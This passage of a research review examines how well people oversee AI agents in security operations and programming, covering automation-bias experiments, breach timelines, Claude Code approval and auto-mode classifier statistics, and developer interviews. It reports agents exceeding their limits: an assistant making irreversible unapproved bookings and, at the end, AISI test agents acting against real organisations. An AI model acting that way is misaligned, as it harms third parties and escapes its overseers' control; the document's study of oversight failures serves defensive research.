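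Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image collections, in sequences of 100 or 200 images, with simulated experts. In one set of tests, they scored each method by its average accuracy over all possible divisions of work between model and expert. FALCON beat its best rival by less than one percentage point when the expert hardly tired and by five points when the expert tired quickly, so its value depends on how fast real experts tire.

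One curve comes from a study of real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read in a row. That decline is serious but much slower than the one in Turan's model, where reliability drops by 80 points in 40 reviews.

The difference could reverse Turan's conclusion. Suppose a reviewer of agent actions initially caught 78% of the dangerous ones, and that rate fell by 12 percentage points per 100 reviews. Cutting the reviews from 125 to 80 would raise the average detection rate by less than three points. If the guard itself let through even 4% of the dangerous actions as a result, the cut would do more harm than good. If detection declined this slowly, long queues would be a better reason than fatigue to ask reviewers less often.

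*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases when reviewers have limited capacity. DeCCaF estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to judge each case correctly, then assigns a whole batch at once to minimise the expected cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's limit. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, that analyst gets the cases where the advantage matters most. DeCCaF can learn from records in which only one analyst judged each case, the kind most organisations have.

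The researchers, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. However, the simulated analysts handle their last case of the day as carefully as their first, as long as they stay within the limit. Working in batches also suits bank applications better than ransomware, where the response can't wait for a batch to fill.

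### What data on real reviewers would settle

A SOC can't use either method to decide where to set its limits, because nobody has measured the curve for people who review security escalations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines the quantity to measure as *ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)*, the drop in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and time *t*. Its evidence for such a drop comes from analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports.

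Tests of working analysts are rare. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) found 55 user studies in its literature search, of which only 14 clearly used SOC professionals alone. In the paper's own study, 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC judged six cases built from real alarms. They were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Six selected cases can't establish a general accuracy rate, but if the reviewer in the server example were right 83% of the time instead of 95%, the average loss from asking and waiting ten minutes would rise from 145 to 253, before accounting for any fatigue.

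To fit a curve, a SOC would need to record when each question arrived, when the analyst answered it, how many cases the analyst had already handled and how long ago the last break was. It would also need the right answer to each question, because an analyst's approval doesn't show whether the decision was right. Records from ordinary shifts could mislead, because busy nights may also bring harder cases. Varying the number of escalations at random and giving analysts similar cases early and late in their shifts would be better. Comparing the first hour on a Monday with the first hour on a Friday would help separate tiredness within a shift from indifference learned over months. FALCON can't represent that indifference, because its experts start each session fully recovered.

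Real attacks are too rare for such a test, so someone would have to plant synthetic ones. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes how to inject them into a SOC's systems and compare analysts who see more or fewer irrelevant alerts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as big as the radiologists', from 78% to 66%, a SOC would need about 215 planted attacks early in shifts and about 215 late in shifts. Planting one of each per night would take seven months, or less if several SOCs pooled their results.

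## Do people notice when an AI system is wrong?

The worked example of the renamed files assumed a reviewer who is right 95% of the time. Researchers can test such assumptions by giving people a machine that makes known mistakes and counting how many they catch.

A reviewer can let a mistake through in several ways, and more diligence would help only if the reviewer hasn't looked at the evidence. One analyst approves isolating the server without opening the evidence. Another reads all of it but overlooks that the engineers postponed their migration. A third notices the discrepancy but approves anyway, assuming the agent knows better.

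Many failures to notice an AI system's errors are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

### An imperfect aid in a simulated cockpit

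Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. For half of them, an automated aid announced each event that required them to press a button. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

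The students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

Yet the aid raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. An organisation that looked only at that score would have installed the aid and learned about the new kind of error later.

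The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain these results very well. They seem to have missed events because they weren't watching the gauges while steering. It is harder to tell why they followed wrong instructions, because a button press doesn't show whether a student ignored the gauge or read it and believed the aid instead.

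Professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects both novices and experts, and simple practice doesn't fix it. A night analyst with a queue of alerts works under these conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the same bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias seems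 to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned, but they knew less about what was going on and performed worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

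The meta-analysis used rank correlations, where 1 means that more automation always went with better performance and −1 means that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a breakdown. The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, although only six of the experiments included that change. In the server example, this is the change from an agent that lays out the evidence for ransomware and for a migration to one that recommends isolating the server.

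These results are only partly relevant to whether people notice errors. In the breakdowns, the automation stopped working and the person had to take over by hand, whereas a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one.

Most of the participants were students, which led to a dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the simulated plant had failed, while the automated system guiding the operators kept working. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when the automation itself is wrong. They also pointed out that few crews took part, and that the operators' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

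The point about the valve is a convincing reason to discount one piece of contrary evidence, but it isn't evidence in favour. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect in real workplaces remains an open question.

### Checking without finding the fault

The most detailed recent account of how checking fails comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a visible fault, which made a set of automatic tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a hidden fault that the tests did not catch.

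Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the automatic tests covered only basic functions. They readily noticed the visible faults, but fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
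| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In 33 of the 43 failures, people looked further but did not find the fault. Only six failures came from not looking further.

For example, in one task an agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

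The renamed files pose a similar problem. Suppose an analyst rereads the alert, repeats the agent's search of the change calendar and asks the agent whether it is sure. All three checks confirm the same thing, that nobody has planned a migration for tonight. The analyst would learn more by opening one of the renamed files or phoning the engineers.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the hidden fault and 4.12 when they had not. Asking SOC analysts how sure they are of an approval may therefore reveal very little about whether it is correct.

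People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed a fault. These ratings averaged 4.14 for the faults they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed, and were most informative when the researchers compared each person's ratings with one another. Successful attempts also took longer, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair. People who succeeded spent more of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

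After the first round, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. They made extra checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second round they targeted the checks better and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence did not become more accurate.

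A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds, it is a problem for a SOC, where a decent agent will be right many times in a row between failures.

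Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of working with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Security analysts with planted AI errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the closest experiment to work in a SOC. In this randomised trial, 167 professional security analysts judged whether emails were malicious. The emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial evaluated Microsoft's own AI agent.

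The agent judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts and replacing the agent's reasons with plausible ones from similar emails. Each analyst worked through 25 emails, including one malicious email the agent appeared to clear and one harmless email it appeared to flag. One group of 56 analysts saw the verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without any AI. Another group received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know an agent was involved.

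| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong with the agent | Analysts wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrongly | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correctly | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", correctly | 12% | 18% |

The harm came when the agent wrongly cleared malicious emails. Analysts who saw it clear one were almost three times as likely to miss the email as analysts working alone. This resembles the omission errors in the simulated cockpit, because a busy person takes a "not malicious" verdict to mean there is nothing to look at.

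For wrong "malicious" verdicts, the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance. Each analyst saw only one such verdict, so the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in errors to a 25-point rise. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp these verdicts, noting that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. The extra time is decent evidence of effort, but the trial does not rule out rubber-stamping.

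Relying on the agent was also reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. In an average set of 25 emails, analysts who saw the verdicts wrongly flagged about four fewer of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, and missed 0.29 more malicious ones. They therefore avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each additional attack they missed. The trial awarded four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, so this trade-off raised the analysts' scores. A company that loses a password to an intruder might consider a missed attack far more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

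Bono argues that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product already works this way, so no human checks those emails. But the analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails the agent wrongly cleared. If an agent flags 80 of every 100 malicious emails, and analysts review only flagged emails and confirm 88% of the malicious ones, they stop about 70. Reviewing the cleared emails too would stop about 11 more. Whether that justifies reading a great many harmless emails depends on how many malicious ones the agent misses.

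These error rates would also change the calculation for the server. Suppose the agent recommends isolation, and the analyst approves 88% of the time when the attack is real and 54% of the time when it is not. With a ten-minute wait and no throttling, the average loss from asking rises from 145 to 418, not far below the 500 from isolating the server at once. Judging an email differs from judging a migration, so this only illustrates how quickly the value of asking can shrink.

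*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) offers a partial comparison from a working SOC, where an AI companion drafted verdicts on analysts' tickets. The companion and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets, all of which the companion had marked "malicious" and the analysts closed as benign. Six were judgement calls. In the other, the analyst caught an error by the companion, which had treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's reference notes as if it were on the computer under investigation, although it had found no matching activity there.

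The paper takes this as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant. But this is only one error, and counting disagreements misses any mistakes the analysts shared. None of the seven disagreements involved an analyst overturning a "benign" draft, which is where Bono's analysts did worst. The companion may never have wrongly cleared anything, or it may have done so without anyone noticing.

### Supervising an autonomous defender

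Researchers appear to have run very few experiments in which people supervise a cyber-defence agent and try to catch mistakes planted among its actions. The closest studies compare people with agents instead of having one supervise the other.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports on 134 rounds of attack and defence on a practice network, with human operators and several automated defenders. The agent that lost least to the attacks also had the highest defence costs, because it reacted to more events and disabled more systems. The human operators were best at avoiding false alerts, which kept their total costs low. A supervisor of such an agent would need the same skill to recognise an unnecessary shutdown. But these operators were defending the network themselves and had not spent hours watching an agent make correct decisions.

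In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 software and IT workers recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks defended a six-node network over 40 rounds. They made the final defensive choice in every round, and automated defenders played the same game for comparison. The design can show how well people choose defences, but not whether they would stop an agent that was about to isolate the wrong machine.

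*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a task closer to ordinary triage. Participants judged real and false alerts with AI recommendations and four styles of explanation, and the software logged each time they changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. The count of changes includes both corrected mistakes and new ones, so it has to be read together with accuracy.

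### Following flawed advice, and rejecting good advice

In the experiments so far, people had to discover that the machine was wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which it told participants about the flaw in advance, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

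About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic counted.

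The warning did not change how often people took the advice. They were equally likely to follow the generic model and the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias.

The Commission's own summaries differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Both can be true if overseers gave little weight to advice from either the fair or the unfair model.

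The generic model was also more accurate, at about 92% against 85% for lending and 91% against 85% for hiring, so professionals whose pay depended on the result had a reason to follow it. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment shows people tolerating a flaw they know about, which is a different problem from failing to notice one. An analyst could similarly tolerate an agent that isolates old servers too readily if nobody in the company ever gets blamed for caution.

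People also sometimes overrule an AI system that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the US public and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, responded to advice from an AI system. Only 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets followed incorrect advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. The experiment did not test whether people notice a problem that the AI fails to mention.

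In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Rejecting good advice from the AI helps to explain the second finding. Adding a person tended to improve results when the person was the better judge and worsen them when the AI was. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so the AI systems they tested are now outdated.

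Bono's later figures show a similar pattern. An agent that is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and finds 80% of malicious emails would alone stop 80 attacks in 100. After analysts reviewed the emails it flagged, 88% of the remaining "malicious" verdicts were right, but only about 70 attacks in 100 were stopped, because the analysts had dismissed some real ones. Analysts working without an agent found 79% of the malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they called malicious really were. Human review of the agent's flags reduced false alarms but let more attacks through, which may or may not be what a SOC wants.

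### How far the laboratory resembles a SOC

Reported rates of following wrong advice range from 3.9% among the cadets to 65% among the students in the simulated cockpit. This range is too wide for any single number to represent the human error rate in a SOC. The experiments also differ from real work in some ways that raise the rates and others that lower them.

Mistakes are far more common in experiments than they should be at work. The cockpit aid failed in 12 of 100 events, and the programming agent was wrong in four of six tasks. If a SOC's agent is wrong in one of every 200 isolation requests and an analyst reviews five requests a night, the analyst will see a mistake about once in 40 shifts. Dissanayake and colleagues suspect that even a single correct task can dull people's attention. If so, 199 correct requests could dull it much more, and the experiments would overstate how often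 people notice mistakes at work.

Low stakes probably make study participants check less. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more." The analysts in Bono's trial earned between $35 and $85 for a good-faith effort, depending on their speed and accuracy, and spent just under a minute on each email. Someone who would have to explain a payroll outage would presumably spend longer on a decision about the server, unless several other questions were waiting.

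Experienced analysts may do better than these averages, because many participants were novices, skill helped the programmers, and cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But this isn't assured, given the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. Analysts also know things about their workplace that laboratory participants couldn't, such as which team forgets to update its tickets. However, Bono's participants had all the evidence for each email in one folder, while an analyst working at night may have to wake a colleague to get it.

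The systems in these studies are dated or artificial too. The cockpit aid ran on a 1990s personal computer, and the hiring and lending models were trained in 2023 on data from 528 people. Even in the newest experiments, researchers planted the faults by hand. Bono gave the wrong verdicts generic reasons that only avoided contradicting the email. A current agent that makes a real mistake would usually give reasons that fit the case in detail, which could be harder to doubt. It might also mention the weak point in its evidence, which would make the mistake easier to catch. Researchers could test this by collecting a recent agent's own mistakes and giving them to working analysts, mixed in with a realistic number of correct decisions.

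## Do people intervene effectively in live security work and agent deployments?

Interventions are harder to judge in live work than in experiments, where the researcher plants the mistake and so knows the right answer. Logs of live work may show that an analyst acknowledged an alert or that a programmer stopped an agent, but they rarely show whether that was right. Large breaches are a partial exception, because investigators later work out what the intruder was doing when each warning arrived.

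### Target's unanswered alerts

*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press accounts and outside analyses, reconstructs the theft of card data from the US retailer. Intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, reportedly with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and had infected most of its tills by 30 November. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November the intruders installed software on that server to send the stolen data out, and FireEye, Target's newer detection system, issued an urgent alert. It issued more when they updated the software on 2 and 3 December. The data began to leave on 2 December.

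Target's staff therefore had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the first transfer of stolen data, which is plenty of time to investigate one server. They learned of the breach only on 12 December, when the US Department of Justice contacted the company. Three days later they removed most of the malware and the intruders lost their foothold, but by then the intruders had taken the details of 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

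The alerts reached people who could have acted on them, and because FireEye's automatic deletion was turned off, they had to remove the malware themselves. It is less clear why nobody did. FireEye labelled the threat only "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee speculates that staff could have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many of them. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) quotes Target's finance chief telling senators that the company was asking hard questions about "the judgments that were made at that time". His wording suggests that someone assessed the alerts and decided not to act, rather than that nobody opened them.

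Automatic deletion might have blocked the transfers. But the intruders already controlled the tills and installed new versions of their software within days, so they might well have tried another route. Deletion would have allowed more time for an investigation, but someone would still have had to start one.

### The Irish health service's six warnings

Early on 14 May 2021, criminals ran ransomware across the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. They had been inside its network for eight weeks, since an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, describes in unusual detail the warnings that preceded the ransomware. It refers to the hospitals by letter.

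| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects two tools common in ransomware attacks on the first infected computer | No analyst picked it up | Nothing |
| 7 May | Antivirus software detects one of those tools on six servers | Nobody at the HSE, until a supplier pointed it out five days later | Nothing in the meantime |
| 10 May | Hospital C's antivirus software detects the same tool | Hospital C's staff, who asked their security supplier for advice | The supplier called the risk low, and the hospital did not investigate |
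| 12 May | The HSE's security supplier reports alerts on two servers | The HSE's security operations team | Ran the scans that the supplier requested, the same day |
| 12 May, late evening | Hospital A reports an intrusion that seems to come from the HSE | The HSE's central IT office | Investigated, and decided that Hospital A was the source |
| 13 May | The supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The HSE's security operations team | Asked colleagues to restart the servers |

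People responded to the last four warnings within about a day but failed to contain the attack. A SOC that measured only how quickly analysts acknowledge alerts would have rated its response on 12 May as good.

Hospital C had the authority to open an investigation and sensibly asked its supplier for expert advice first. The supplier reasoned that the antivirus software had already dealt with the threat, but according to PwC's timeline, the software had failed to quarantine the files. The ransomware ran at Hospital C four days later.

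The HSE's security team could order scans and restarts but was poorly placed to do more. Nobody called the outside incident-response service that the HSE had under contract. No senior manager was responsible for cybersecurity as a whole, and the HSE had no written plan for responding to a cyberattack. The security operations team had five staff, in a health service with more than 70,000 devices. PwC attributes the failure to a lack of expertise to interpret the alerts and the absence of any process for deciding what to do next.

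In the most painful case, Hospital A sent a warning with the right information to an office that could use it, about 25 hours before the encryption began. HSE staff confirmed that the two addresses the hospital had asked about belonged to HSE servers, but still decided that the threat was coming from the hospital. They did not connect the warning with the supplier's emails about the same intruder.

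Two organisations did better against the same attacker. Hospital A brought in incident responders on 12 May, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, changed its firewalls and used security software it already had. The ransomware did not run there. Ireland's Department of Health received an alert from its supplier on 13 May, contacted the country's National Cyber Security Centre and had new protective software installed on most of its systems. The new software blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of the department's systems.

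These interventions are some of the clearest examples of people acting correctly in live security work, because the neighbouring networks show what happened without such action. They were only partly successful, since the intruder had already exposed some of Hospital A's data. PwC thinks the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded the same way. That seems plausible, although a single hospital is much easier to secure in a day than a national network with tens of thousands of obsolete computers.

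The HSE did act decisively once the damage was visible. The ransomware started at about one in the morning, hospitals began reporting failures at 2:50, and by 5:10 engineers were on a call where they decided to disconnect the national health network. The HSE then switched off all its IT systems. This shut the attacker out, but it also left hospitals across the country without patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers released a decryption key after six days.

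Target had days to respond, and the HSE had six weeks from its first warning, so neither failed because the attacker moved too fast for human approval. Both also had software configured to report threats without removing them, including the antivirus software on the HSE's servers. Restricting software in this way can be wise, as the McAfee outage shows, but only if a person reliably responds to the reports.

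### Permission prompts in programming

Inquiries follow disasters, so they can't show how often people respond well under ordinary conditions. Programming tools can give a better idea, because they record every approval and refusal. The figures below come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers believe it needs little supervision.

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97% and says such a high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex.

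The approval rate alone can't show whether people intervene effectively. Suppose ten of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those ten and approve 99%. A careless reviewer who refused 30 harmless commands and approved all ten dangerous ones would look stricter, with an approval rate of 97%.

Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code submitted for approval. A plan gives the user more to disagree with than a single command does. But people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, so this figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught either.

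Many users also set the agent to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An organisation may therefore believe that its staff approve the agent's actions when they have set it to act without asking.

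To test the approvals directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with the agent in an artificial environment, and at some point in each session the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. The published totals imply this breakdown:

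| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Of the 116 that auto mode missed, the testers had refused only six, or about 5% (right-hand column), so adding the testers as a second check would have stopped very few more. People might review commands more carefully if they saw only a few difficult ones instead of a long series of prompts, but the study did not test this.

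The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is some of the evidence that Turan's model of a tiring reviewer lacked, but it suggests a different curve. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, and they would have had more to lose in a company's live systems.

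Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comes closer to a measure of outcomes, but users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the task. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag trivial problems more readily in one mode, the share of serious ones will differ even if the two modes are equally safe.

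Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans from 14 August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action.

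The classifier hands control back to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, with nobody to ask, the software ends the session. Stopping is a safer default for a programming task than for a defender in the middle of an attack.

The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach anything that would do serious harm.

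### Interruptions and questions

A programmer can also let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong, which puts the human on the loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9% over a similar range of experience, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

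Anthropic sees this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The numbers are consistent with that, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often. A rise of four percentage points also doesn't show whether interruptions make up for the checks those users gave up.

Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. So perhaps half of the interruptions were responses to something going wrong. The data don't show how many of those improved the result, or how many mistakes went by without an interruption.

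A SOC that counts how often analysts reverse automatic containment has the same difficulty. Suppose an agent isolates 100 computers in a month and analysts reconnect five. The agent may have made five mistakes and the analysts caught them all, or it may have made 20 and they missed 15. Or the analysts may have reconnected five infected computers. To tell these apart, someone has to investigate both the reversals and a random sample of the isolations that nobody reversed.

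Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic thinks this pattern suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. That warning is worth taking seriously because agents in some benchmarks often failed to ask for facts they needed.

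Anthropic's figures for software that other companies build on its models are rougher. In a sample of nearly a million actions, Claude classified 73% as having a person in the loop in some way and 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible, though some of those may have been simulated. It found human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes recorded it where manual checks found none.

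### How developers say they supervise agents

Interviews can help to show what users were thinking, which logs don't record. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Participants described setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing the result.

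The developers rarely watched the agent run. Most never looked closely at its account of its reasoning, and those who read it mostly skimmed. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. This is consistent with Anthropic's data, in which a share of interruptions came from a slow or stuck agent, and it suggests that "active monitoring" overstates how closely people watch. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could manage with so little oversight because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

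When the developers did step in, it didn't always work. One developer found that an agent would not get back on track after a correction, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. That is practical when the agent is writing code, but harder when it has already changed half the firewalls in a company.

The developers put most of their effort into planning and reviewing the work afterwards. They broke tasks into small pieces, argued with the agent about its design and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. Several then treated the agreed plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. This may help explain why users reject so many plans and so few commands. People focus on the stages that are easiest to oversee, but an agent can gradually depart from a sensible plan through individual commands.

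The developers used other shortcuts in their reviews. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although Dissanayake and colleagues showed that code with hidden faults can pass. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, some trusted the agent, and one felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, though such agreement is weak evidence if both agents learned from much the same material.

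Some developers supervised the agent more closely. One read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let the agent work freely on prototypes but reviewed its changes to established products more strictly than a human colleague's work. The interviews cover only what a small group of heavy users believed they did, and they don't measure how many errors those users caught. But they are good evidence that approval, interruption and review can each mean anything from close reading to a quick glance.

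Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards also depends on being able to undo them. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. In August 2026, however, ASD (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The harm was small, but any review came too late to prevent it.

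### The AI Security Institute's runaway tests

In July 2026, people stopped AI agents that were acting outside their instructions. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, was testing models' hacking abilities. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during the test. The agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The team declared a security incident and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

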